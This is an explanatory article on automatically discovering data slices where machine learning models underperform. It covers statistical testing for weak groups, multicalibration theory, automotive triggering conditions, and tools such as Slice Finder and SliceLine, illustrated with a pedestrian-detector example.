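# Automatic discovery of systematic weaknesses and underperforming data slices in learned models

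## What a systematic weakness is and why average accuracy hides it

A slice, or subgroup, is a subset of data whose members share some property, such as photographs taken at night or chest X-rays of children. Slice discovery is the search for slices on which a trained machine learning model performs clearly worse than it does overall. Developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy on a test set, which can stay high even when the model often fails on one kind of input. Since the late 2010s, researchers have written slice discovery methods, algorithms that take a trained model and labelled test data and return groups on which the model may be weak.

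Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector, a model that marks the people in pictures from a car's camera, on 10,000 pedestrians. It misses 600 of them, or 6%, but it misses some groups more often than others.

| Group | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing at dusk | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 480 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

The overall miss rate is a weighted average, 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 5% = 6%, in which the weak group counts for only 4% because it makes up 4% of the test set. Even if the detector had missed all 400 people in dark clothing at dusk, the overall rate would have been only 8.8%. The average can also improve while the weakness gets worse. A new version that misses 200 of the 400 (50%) and 384 of the other 9,600 (4%) has an overall miss rate of 5.84%, so engineers who compare the two versions by that figure will pick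 the new one, even though it misses more people in dark clothing at dusk.

Looking through the errors is of limited help, since four in five missed pedestrians come from outside the weak group. The group also makes up 4% of the test set, but its share may be different on the road. For a car that drives mostly on winter evenings, the share could be 40%, and the same detector would then miss 15% of pedestrians.

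### The discovery problem

A slicing function defines a group, or slice, precisely. It takes an input and its correct label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not. The error gap is the error rate on the slice minus the error rate on all the data, here 30% − 6% = 24 percentage points. A threshold, written as τ or ε in papers, sets how large the gap must be to count as a systematic weakness.

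Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, put these pieces together as follows. Take a fixed model f, labelled data, and a loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. (If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the error rate.) Find slicing functions g such that, for each of them,

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g(X, Y) = 1] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε

and such that the group is as coherent as possible. E stands for the expected value over the whole population from which the data come, X for an input and Y for its label. The data must be held out, which means that the developers kept them away from training. Deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, as Yu and colleagues note, and the few mistakes left there carry little information about how the model will do on anything new.

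Papers differ in what they compare the slice with. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which gives an early formal statement, compares it with the examples outside the slice, making the gap in the pedestrian example 25 points instead of 24. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) compares within one class of object, such as stop signs in snow with all stop signs. No theory determines how large the gap must be, either. *Domino* calls the threshold application-dependent and uses ten points of accuracy for the models trained in that study, while Johnson and colleagues use twenty points as an illustration.

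The inequality alone allows a useless solution, in which g returns 1 exactly where the model is wrong. The slice then consists of the 600 missed pedestrians, its error rate is 100%, and no other group can have a larger gap than its 94 points. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that such a selection adds nothing to the tester's existing list of mistakes. An engineer cannot use it to predict which pedestrians the detector will miss, because nobody can place a pedestrian in the slice until the detector has missed her.

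In ordinary software testing, one wrong output is a bug. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with machine learning, where evaluators judge a model by its accuracy over a distribution of inputs. A single mistake therefore does not count as a bug, and evaluators have to generalise from individual errors to the problem behind them.

Coherence has to supply that generalisation, and it is the harder half of the problem to define formally. Johnson and colleagues call a slice coherent if a single human-understandable concept unites it, a definition that readers can follow but that is hard for an optimiser to use. Yu and colleagues complain that the field had no proper measure of coherence that works without extra information, such as predefined slice labels. Coherence is easier to define for tables, because a group can be a rule. *Automated Data Slicing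 for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool that looks for groups with a large enough and statistically significant effect, puts rules with fewer conditions first, and rejects any rule that a shorter one could replace. The rule "Country = Germany" is coherent because it is short and its terms already mean something, whereas the pixels of a photograph provide no such terms.

### Where candidate groups come from

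A set of 10,000 pedestrians has 2^10,000 subsets, so every method must restrict which subsets it considers. This restriction largely determines which weaknesses the method can find and how easily people can describe them.

The simplest candidate slices come from metadata, the attributes that accompany each example, such as the weather, the hour, or how much of a pedestrian a parked car hides. An algorithm searches the values of these attributes and their combinations ("dark clothing and dusk"), so every slice it returns already has a name. For a driving system, the attributes can follow the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Gannamaneni and colleagues favour this arrangement, arguing that slices along such dimensions match what safety experts already care about and help developers decide which data to gather.

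Such a search cannot find a property that nobody recorded. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example that some models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These models often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal, yet the metadata may not record the drain. The presence of such unlabelled subgroups within a labelled class is called hidden stratification. Analysts also tend to slice by whatever properties are readily available. Yang and colleagues examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing model evaluations, and found 17 kinds of slicing criteria. Almost all were existing annotations or properties that a simple program can compute, such as text length.

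Methods that don't use metadata usually work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input, and similar inputs tend to have embeddings that lie close together. An algorithm can search this space for regions where errors are dense. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, does this for photographs using embeddings from CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so Domino can label each group with the phrase nearest to it. Stanford AI Lab's post on the method, *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, describes running Domino on a standard image classifier and examining the cars that the classifier failed to recognise. Two of the resulting groups seemed to consist of race cars and of cars photographed from the inside. The great advantage of this approach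 is that nobody had to think of car interiors beforehand. The drawback is that nearness in an embedding is only a proxy for shared meaning, so a cluster may mix several conditions or contain only part of one.

The search can also start from a hypothesis, a sentence describing a condition under which someone suspects that the model underperforms. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes conditions that might be difficult for a bicycle detector, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground", and a vision-language model scores how well each object in the test images fits them. SemSlicer, a tool by Yang and colleagues, does something similar for text that an analyst wants to check. Their running example is a toxicity classifier that seems to flag harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" and "islam" misses comments that mention only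 Saudi Arabia or Turkey, so SemSlicer has a language model read every comment and decide whether it belongs in the group. Sentences can express relations between things, such as a cyclist half hidden by a car, better than separate tags can. But group membership then depends on the judgement of a second model, which also makes mistakes.

In practice, methods can combine these routes. Gannamaneni and colleagues use CLIP to generate missing metadata for a set of street images, then search the resulting table as they would any other.

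### Three tests

Whatever its origin, a group that a method returns is so far an observation about a finite set of test examples. Its value depends on whether the weakness persists on new data, and whether people can name it correctly and act on it.

It can be hard to tell whether a weakness is persistent, because a search looks at many groups and small groups have noisy error rates. If a detector's true miss rate is 6%, it will miss three or more of ten randomly chosen pedestrians about 1.9% of the time. A search through a thousand such groups should therefore turn up about 19 with an apparent miss rate of 30% or higher by chance alone. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 400 people at dusk, where a 6% rate predicts 24 misses, give or take five, and the detector made 120. A high error rate in a subgroup can also come from noisy grouping, or from a vision-language model that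 reports a match where there is none, as Zhang and colleagues warn. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, likewise find that some discovered slices reflect noisy failures. The obvious safeguard is to find the slice on one set of data and measure its gap on another.

An analyst can lose a real weakness by naming it too broadly. Suppose an analyst looks at the missed pedestrians from the weak group and notices the dark clothing but not the time of day. Suppose also that 1,600 people in the test set wear dark clothing, 1,200 of them in daylight, where the detector misses 60 (5%). The slice "dark clothing" then contains 180 misses among 1,600 people, or 11.25%. The gap has shrunk from 24 points to about 5, so the slice no longer counts as a weakness under a ten-point threshold, even though every picture the analyst looked at showed dark clothing. Johnson and colleagues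 make the general point that even when most images in an underperforming slice fit a description, the model may not underperform on all images that fit it. They therefore test the description by collecting new images that match it and computing the gap on those.

Errors in automatic labels can similarly dilute a gap. If CLIP labels 400 pedestrians as dark-clothed at dusk but is right about only 240, the detector would be expected to miss 72 of those 240 and 8 of the other 160. The measured miss rate would then be 20%, while the true rate is 30%. This calculation assumes that CLIP's errors are independent of the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold, plausibly because a dim, half-covered figure is hard for both models.

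A name may also describe the group correctly without identifying why the model fails on it. Konforti and colleagues object that most methods that explain their slices take the explanation from a separate language-based model, which has no connection to how the analysed model reached its prediction. Someone who only wants to know when to distrust the detector doesn't need the cause, but someone who wants to repair it probably does.

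Finally, a reported weakness should be something people can act on. A label such as "region 17 of the embedding space" doesn't tell anyone what to do. By contrast, a company that learns its detector fails on stop signs in snow could, as Johnson and colleagues describe, gather more footage in snowy regions or delay the launch there. If the hypothesis is false, the effort is wasted at best, and the attempted repair may worsen the model on other groups. Some weaknesses are real and correctly described but require no action. The Stanford post notes that Waymo, a self-driving car company, may not care whether a model recognises photographs of car interiors, whereas a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a great deal about race cars.

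### Why a weak slice is only a candidate for a triggering condition

A systematic weakness in a road vehicle's software matters because of how it makes the vehicle behave. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise although no component has broken, for example because the software cannot correctly perceive the surroundings. Its central term is the triggering condition, a "specific condition of a scenario" that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The standard's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. Safety arguments for automated vehicles depend partly on finding such conditions.

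According to the standard, a condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system, such as the camera's detector. That element then gives a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, either alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an error model for driving automation that builds on the standard, treats the trigger as a combination of scenario conditions, and dark clothing at dusk is one such combination.

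A slice statistic covers only the early part of this chain. The 30% refers to people the detector missed in single pictures. The detector may find the same person a moment later, a lidar (a laser range sensor) may detect her, or she may be standing well away from the car's path. ISO calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" when nobody has yet established that it can start a hazardous reaction, and a newly discovered slice belongs in that category.

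Even the link between the condition and the detector's errors needs checking. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, searched for unknown conditions that degrade lidar perception, using about 20,000 recorded instances, mostly from European highways. Experts first drew up a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which, with probabilities estimated from the data. A statistical test then picked out scenes that fitted the network badly, and the experts sorted these into acceptable random occurrences and scenes that showed a new condition. They added each new condition to the network and reran the test. One of the scenes contained cars loaded on a trailer but also had errors in its ground-truth labels, so an apparent weakness may lie partly in the labelling.

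The method also allows for confounding, in which one factor drives two others and makes them look causally connected. For example, dense traffic may directly raise the number of missed vehicles and also cause more vehicles to block one another from view. Similarly, misses that seem to be caused by dark clothing at dusk might be caused by distance or by glare from a low sun, and a table of miss rates by clothing and hour cannot separate these explanations. The experts could still judge the evidence inconclusive after a favourable retest.

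## Theory: what a search for weak groups can and cannot establish

Even a short list of attributes produces many slices to test. Nine yes/no attributes, such as dark clothing or rain, give 18 slices, because each has two values. They also form 36 pairs with four combinations each, which adds 144 slices for a total of 162. If the pedestrian detector's true miss rate is 6% in every slice, no slice is weak, but a tester who checks each one at the 5% level should still expect about eight false alarms (162 × 0.05 = 8.1). These tend to come in clusters because the slices overlap. For example, an unlucky run of misses among people in dark clothing also raises the miss rate for dark clothing in the rain.

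### Limiting false alarms

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 162 slices is then tested at a level of 0.05/162, or about 0.0003. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search, at or below 5%. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) contrasts this rate with the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported discoveries. A team that will investigate every reported slice anyway can often accept a false discovery rate of 10%, and will miss fewer real weaknesses by doing so.

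The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the slices by p-value, the probability of seeing at least that many errors if the slice were no worse than average. It reports the k slices with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/162. The tester therefore needs all 162 p-values before reporting any slices, but many searches add conditions step by step and stop once they have found enough slices.

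α-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced, works without a fixed number of tests, and *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* chose it for Slice Finder mainly for that reason. The tester starts with a budget of, say, 0.05 and stakes part of it on each slice. A test that finds nothing costs the stake, while a discovery adds to the budget. With stakes of 0.01 and a reward of 0.05, five failures in a row end the search. If the third test succeeds after two failures, the budget rises from 0.03 to 0.08, enough for eight more tests. It therefore pays to test promising slices early, but the tester has to choose the order without looking at the errors that the tests will use.

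α-investing controls a ratio of two averages, E(V)/E(R), where V is the number of false discoveries and R the number of all discoveries. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that this ratio can be very different from the false discovery rate when results vary a lot. Suppose, as an extreme case, that nine searches in ten report a single slice, which is false, and the tenth reports 191 real ones. The ratio is 0.9/20, or 4.5%, but the false discovery rate, which is the average share of discoveries that are false, is 90%. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that α-investing has no general guarantee for the false discovery rate itself, and gives two other sequential procedures, LOND and LORD, that do.

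### Sample size and the worst slice

A stricter test needs more data. To tell a true error rate p₁ from a baseline p₀, the usual normal approximation gives the number of examples in the slice as

n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where z_α depends on the test level and z_β on the power, the chance of detecting a weakness that exists. Take p₀ = 6%, p₁ = 12%, a one-sided 5% test (z_α = 1.645) and 80% power (z_β = 0.842). The formula gives 123 examples for a single slice. After a Bonferroni correction for 162 slices, z_α rises to 3.42 and n to 328. An exact binomial test needs somewhat more in both cases, because small error counts have a skewed distribution.

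These numbers count only examples inside the slice. If the slice makes up 4% of the test set, the tester needs about 3,100 pedestrians in total for the single test and 8,200 for the corrected one. Extending the search to all combinations of the nine attributes, from one condition up to nine, gives 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 slices but raises the required number per slice only to about 510. But if the attributes are independent and evenly split, a slice with nine conditions holds only one example in 512, so getting 510 examples of it would take a test set of about 260,000.

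Even when a slice passes, its measured error rate is likely to be too high, because the search picked the slice for its high error rate. If 162 separate slices of 100 people each all had a true miss rate of 6%, the worst of them would show about 13% on average. Real slices overlap, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. On a fresh sample, the expected miss rate of the chosen slice is 6% again, because the new errors played no part in the choice. The tester also needs only about 120 examples from the slice, because there is now one slice to check instead of 162. A fresh sample doesn't remove errors in the group labels if it is labelled in the same way.

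A fresh sample provides an independent test for only one round. If an analyst checks a slice, changes its definition and checks it again on the same data, the second definition depends on the first result. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, where their algorithm repeatedly looks for a group with faulty predictions and corrects them. They answered the algorithm's queries using methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any answer can depend on a single example.

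When there is too little data to split, an auditor can compute error bounds that hold for all candidate groups at once. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this with the bootstrap. They redraw the test set many times with replacement, record the largest deviation across all groups each time, and use a high quantile of these deviations to set the margin of error. Because the bounds hold simultaneously in large samples, an auditor can pick the worst group after seeing the data. Estimates for very small groups vary too much for the unweighted version to work, so the method weights deviations by group size, which gives small groups wide bounds.

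The same framework can flag weak groups or certify that others perform adequately. A group without a flag is not certified as adequate, since it may be too small to judge. For flagging, Cherian and Candès accept a looser guarantee on the false discovery rate. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. It flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five points above average, with a false discovery rate of at most 10%.

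### When there are too many groups to list

With 50 yes/no attributes instead of nine, there are about 7 × 10²³ combinations, too many for any computer to test one by one. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) explains why checking each attribute separately is not enough, using the example of a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women.

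Kearns and colleagues measure a violation as the group's share of the population times its gap. An auditor must find a group whose product exceeds a tolerance γ. The weighting makes the statistics manageable, but it can hide small groups. In the earlier example, pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk score 0.04 × 0.24 = 0.0096, so a detector that misses 30% of them would pass an audit with γ = 0.01.

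Data are not the main obstacle. The required sample grows only in proportion to d/ε² for 2^d groups and an estimation error of ε. The obstacle is computation, and here Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. That problem is to find a rule that beats coin-tossing whenever some rule in a given family does so by a margin, even if no rule fits the data perfectly. The connection is fairly intuitive. If a classifier treats one group unusually, membership of that group helps to predict its decisions. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance singles out a group, or its complement, with an unusual rate. (The theorem is for classifiers that accept half of all cases.)

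Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple families, such as "and" combinations of yes/no attributes, so under standard assumptions there are populations on which no algorithm can complete the audit in polynomial time. But ordinary learning algorithms often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit for groups defined over 18 attributes of a crime dataset. If such a heuristic finds a weak group, anyone can verify it by counting errors on new data, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

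### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Another line of work tries to make the predictions themselves right on every group in a large family. Multiaccuracy asks that they be unbiased in each group. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, define it for a family C of test functions c, a predictor f and true labels y:

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α for every c in C.

If c marks the members of a group (and C also contains its negative), the group's share of the population times the difference between its average prediction and average outcome is at most α. A predictor that gives 0.5 to everyone in a half-positive group meets this bound but is useless there, so the bound alone does not limit the number of mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore add the condition that C contains a function within an average distance τ of the labels on the group. If the group's share is γ, its error rate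 is then at most 2(α + τ)/γ. For a group of 4%, even α = τ = 0.001 only guarantees an error rate of at most 10%.

Their algorithm trains an auditor to predict the model's remaining errors, corrects the model where the auditor succeeds, and repeats with fresh data. They tried it on a network that classifies faces by gender, with 855 images for auditing and no information about skin colour. On 415 test images, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%, while for darker-skinned men it rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. The auditor returns a score for each image rather than a named group, so people had to look at the top-scoring images from the second round to see that they were all of dark-skinned women.

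Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which is stricter. It requires that in every group of the family, and for every value v that the model predicts, the average outcome among the members who receive v is close to v. For example, about 70% of the figures at dusk that a detector scores at 0.7 should be pedestrians. Their algorithm needs a sample that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but its running time grows with the number itself. Improving much on that running time is in general again as hard as weak agnostic learning. The loss of accuracy is small, because the squared error is less than 6α above that of the best predictor in a chosen comparison class.

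A multicalibrated model can still have weak slices. If figures at dusk are hard to make out, the model may score many of them near 0.5 and be wrong about half of those. But it cannot be confidently wrong across a whole group in the family. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) makes the link between multicalibration and error-finding exact. A model's predicted probabilities imply an estimate of its own loss on each input. Any second model that improves on this estimate reveals a failure of multicalibration, and any such failure yields a better loss predictor. A slice search that goes beyond reading the model's own confidence is therefore about as hard as auditing for multicalibration.

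Theorists have only recently settled how much data multicalibration needs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, ε⁻³ examples are necessary and sufficient for an error of ε, while calibration on the whole population takes about ε⁻². At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that means a million examples instead of ten thousand. The larger requirement applies when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, and a short, fixed list of groups still needs only about ε⁻² examples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds even higher requirements, ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻⁵, for quantities that have to be estimated in two or three stages.

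Training a multicalibrated model can be easier than checking whether an existing model is multicalibrated. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers a learner that can access the groups only through a subroutine that returns the best-fitting one. This learner can efficiently produce a multicalibrated model from about d/ε³ examples, where d measures the richness of the family of groups. But estimating the multicalibration error of an existing model can be NP-hard, even approximately and even when the subroutine is fast. The error sums absolute deviations over all the predicted values, so the auditor has to find one group and a pattern of over- and underprediction together, and the number of possible patterns doubles with each additional predicted value.

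### Why the data do not determine the grouping

All these results take the family of groups as given. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring the right groups from the examples instead is, in one important sense, impossible. The proof concerns data pooled from several environments, such as places or periods, without a record of which example came from where. Some features are invariant, which means they directly cause the label and relate to it in the same way in every environment. Others are spurious, which means their relation to the label changes between environments.

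In their counterexample, the features are the shape and colour of a handwritten digit, and half the data comes from each of two environments. The percentages measure how often each feature agrees with the label.

| | If shape is invariant | If colour is invariant | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees | 75% and 75% | 80% and 70% | 75% |
| Colour agrees | 80% and 90% | 85% and 85% | 85% |

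Both explanations produce the same pooled data, including how often shape and colour both agree with the label (63.75%), so more examples cannot settle which is true. Lin and colleagues tested this on images where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, which infers the environments from a trained model's behaviour, reached 67.2% accuracy when shape was invariant and 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true environments reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

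Despite the theorem, a search can find groups with many errors, because it can count the errors. The theorem limits the further claim that a grouping has identified the stable cause. For example, if dark clothing usually occurs with glare from a low sun, a clustering algorithm that groups the misses by clothing rather than by glare is relying on an assumption built into its embedding or objective.

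Extra information can help distinguish invariant features from spurious ones. Lin and colleagues use an additional variable, such as time or location, to divide the data, and prove that their method finds the invariant features under two main conditions. First, once the invariant features are known, no division based on the variable may provide further information about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, some such division must show a change in the feature's relation to the label. Both conditions are also necessary for the method, given some technical assumptions. An example's position in the dataset can't be used as the variable, because it allows divisions that depend on the label itself.

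Choosing such a variable requires knowing how the data arose. In a test on classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out of training, using latitude and longitude gave 66.1% accuracy in Africa, while using climate records gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates their first condition.

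## Searches over recorded attributes

Data miners were searching tables for unusual groups two decades before Slice Finder appeared. In the late 1990s, Klösgen and Wrobel formulated the task of subgroup discovery, which is to find the groups in a population where a property of interest, such as an illness or a purchase, is distributed most unusually. Slice discovery is subgroup discovery with a model's mistakes as the property of interest.

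As Atzmueller explains in *Subgroup Discovery* (2015), a rule usually describes each group by joining conditions with "and", such as "clothing = dark and time = dusk". A quality function then ranks the rules, and many of these functions have the form

q = nᵃ × (t_P − t₀), with a between 0 and 1,

where n is the size of the group, t_P the rate of the property in the group, and t₀ the rate in the whole population. For the pedestrian detector, these are miss rates. Suppose that the test set contains 4,000 partly hidden pedestrians, of whom the detector misses 360 (9%), as well as the 400 people in dark clothing at dusk, of whom it misses 120 (30%). With a = 1, the quality is the number of misses beyond what the average rate of 6% predicts, which is 120 for the partly hidden people and 96 for those in dark clothing at dusk. With a = 0.5, the values are 1.9 and 4.8, so the order reverses. The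 right setting depends on whether the tester cares more about the total number of misses or about the danger to each person in the group.

A quality function can also allow a search to skip some groups without evaluating them. Suppose 300 of the pedestrians are walking in the rain and the detector misses 20 of them. A narrower group within the rain can contain at most those 20 misses, so its quality at a = 1 cannot exceed 20 × (1 − 0.06) = 18.8. If a search for the ten best groups has already found ten with higher values, it can skip every combination that includes rain and still return the same answer as a full search. Atzmueller calls such an upper bound an optimistic estimate. Heuristic searches instead follow only the rules that look most promising, so they may miss a weak group whose conditions do not look promising on their own.

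### Slice Finder

Slice Finder applies two tests to each rule. Welch's t-test checks whether the model's average loss is higher in the group S than in the rest of the data S′, allowing for differences in size and variance. The effect size then compares the difference with the spread of the individual losses:

φ = √2 × (mean loss in S − mean loss in S′) / √(variance in S + variance in S′)

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, three groups of pedestrians compare as follows.

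| Group | Size | Miss rate inside | Miss rate outside | t | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing at dusk | 400 | 30% | 5% | 10.9 | 0.70 |
| Dark clothing | 1,600 | 11.25% | 5% | 7.6 | 0.23 |
| Partly hidden | 4,000 | 9% | 4% | 9.6 | 0.20 |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. The effect size distinguishes the severe weakness from the mild one, but the t-values barely do.

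The main search moves through a lattice, which arranges rules in levels by their number of conditions. It starts with the one-condition rules and sets aside those whose effect size is below a threshold T. It tests the rest for significance, largest group first, and each test uses part of an α-investing budget. Rules that pass both checks go into the results. The search extends rules that fail either check by one condition at the next level, skipping any longer rule that would only narrow one already in the results. It stops when it has k rules or runs out of candidates.

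The threshold therefore affects which rules the search examines. With T = 0.4, "dark clothing" does not meet the threshold, so the search adds "dusk" and finds the severe group. With T = 0.2, it accepts "dark clothing" and never examines the combination with dusk. A tester would then see a miss rate of 11% instead of 30%. Slice Finder's interface has a slider for T, so the tester can try several values.

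The tool can also grow a decision tree that separates the model's mistakes from its correct predictions. A tree is easy to read, but its groups don't overlap, so once it splits on one attribute at the top, simple rules about any other attribute are hard to find.

The experiments in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on two tables. One contained census records of about 30,000 people, for whom the model predicted whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The other contained 984 credit card transactions, half of them fraudulent. When the experimenters planted weak groups by flipping labels at random, the lattice search recovered them more accurately than the tree did, and both did better than clustering. On the unaltered census data, the lattice search returned these five rules:

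| Rule | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status = married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Relationship = husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Relationship = wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain = 3103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain = 4386 | 67 | 0.94 |

Husbands and wives total 13,869 people, close to the 14,065 who are married, so the first three rules almost certainly describe one group twice. The other two rules each select people with an exact capital gain in dollars, which is easy to read but hard to interpret. All five rules have a single condition, and the search did not need to go to the next level until the user asked for at least 70 slices. For simplicity, the experimenters assumed in this part of the study that every slice was statistically significant. That assumption matters little for the 14,065 married people, but it matters more for the groups of five and seven people in the decision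 tree's list.

On a sample of 1/128 of the census data, or roughly 230 people, the search ran about a hundred times faster and still had an accuracy of 0.88 relative to the full search. However, this measure counts the people covered by all the slices together, so finding the married group is enough to get most of the score.

### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that Slice Finder's refusal to narrow a rule it has already accepted can hide the slices with the largest errors. Their method gives every rule a score and returns the K rules that score highest:

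score = α(slice error / mean error − 1) − (1 − α)(n / slice size − 1)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset, and α is a weight unrelated to α-investing. The first term raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for a small group. For dark clothing at dusk, the error ratio is 30/6 = 5 and the size ratio is 10,000/400 = 25. With α = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 24 = 2.6. The whole dataset always scores 0.

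| α | Dark clothing at dusk (400 people, 30% missed) | Partly hidden (4,000 people, 9% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.85 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The order changes at α ≈ 0.865. Just below that value, the severe group disappears from the results because SliceLine only returns slices with a score above zero.

Rearranging the formula shows that a slice can score above zero only if it contains more than (1 − α)/α of all the errors. With α = 0.95, this is 5.3%, or at least 32 of the 600 misses, however small the slice is. A group of 100 pedestrians with a miss rate of 30% scores −1.15, and would need a rate of 38% to appear in the results. At α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balancing the two terms and list as a default in their pseudocode, no slice can score above zero, because it would have to contain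 more than 100% of the errors. Their experiments mostly use α = 0.95.

SliceLine avoids checking every rule by computing bounds on the score. Adding a condition can only remove examples, so a longer rule covers no more examples and no more misses than any of the shorter rules it combines. Its error rate can still be higher, because the number of examples is the denominator. SliceLine therefore computes the highest score that any allowed size could produce within these limits. In the rain example, a longer rule covers at most 300 people and 20 misses, so its score cannot exceed about −1.5. SliceLine drops that rule and every rule that extends it without checking them against the data. It also drops rules that cannot beat the current top K and rules with too few examples (by default, fewer than 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is greater).

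Matrix multiplication is then used to evaluate the remaining rules. Each example becomes a row of zeros and ones with a column for every attribute value, such as "dark", "light", "dusk" and "day". Each rule becomes a similar row, with ones for its conditions. The dot product of the two rows is the number of conditions the example meets, so an example belongs to a two-condition slice exactly when the product is 2. Multiplying two large matrices computes this for all examples and all candidate rules at once. Counting the matches in each column of the result gives the slice sizes, and adding up the errors of the matching examples gives the total error of each slice. Because the matrices are mostly zeros, sparse linear algebra software can process them quickly and spread the work over many machines.

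On 32,561 census records with 14 attributes, the search examined rules of up to 12 conditions before it ran out of candidates. It took at most 68 seconds under any setting, and 5.6 seconds with a limit of three conditions. On three larger datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, so the search was exact only up to that length. Two of these datasets had so many correlated attributes that even long rules covered many examples, and the third had thousands of one-condition rules that covered enough examples to qualify. On one of the three, with 2.5 million US census records, the search evaluated 12,021 rules with two conditions and 27,288 with three.

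SliceLine's largest test used one day of data from the advertising company Criteo, with 192 million rows and about 76 million attribute values. Only 209 of those values occurred often enough to meet the minimum group size. SliceLine then evaluated about 29,000 rules combining up to six conditions, and finished in 42 minutes on a cluster of 13 machines. Much of the speed thus comes from discarding rare values. At the default minimum of 1% of rows, the search would miss any group of fewer than 1.9 million rows.

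Sagadeeva and Boehm report scores, sizes and run times but none of the rules that SliceLine found. They had to create labels for the US census records by clustering, so the model's errors on that data have no practical meaning. The experiments are good evidence that exhaustive search is feasible on large tables, but they don't show whether the top slices make sense to a person. SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that large minimum sizes, a short list of results and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely, but this argument is less convincing when the minimum is 32 examples.

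### DivExplorer

*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) presents DivExplorer. Unlike Slice Finder, which stops its search early, DivExplorer computes the error rate of every rule whose support, the share of the data it covers, meets a chosen minimum. It identifies these rules with frequent itemset mining, a family of algorithms for finding combinations of values that often occur together. These algorithms are efficient because a combination can be frequent only if all its parts are.

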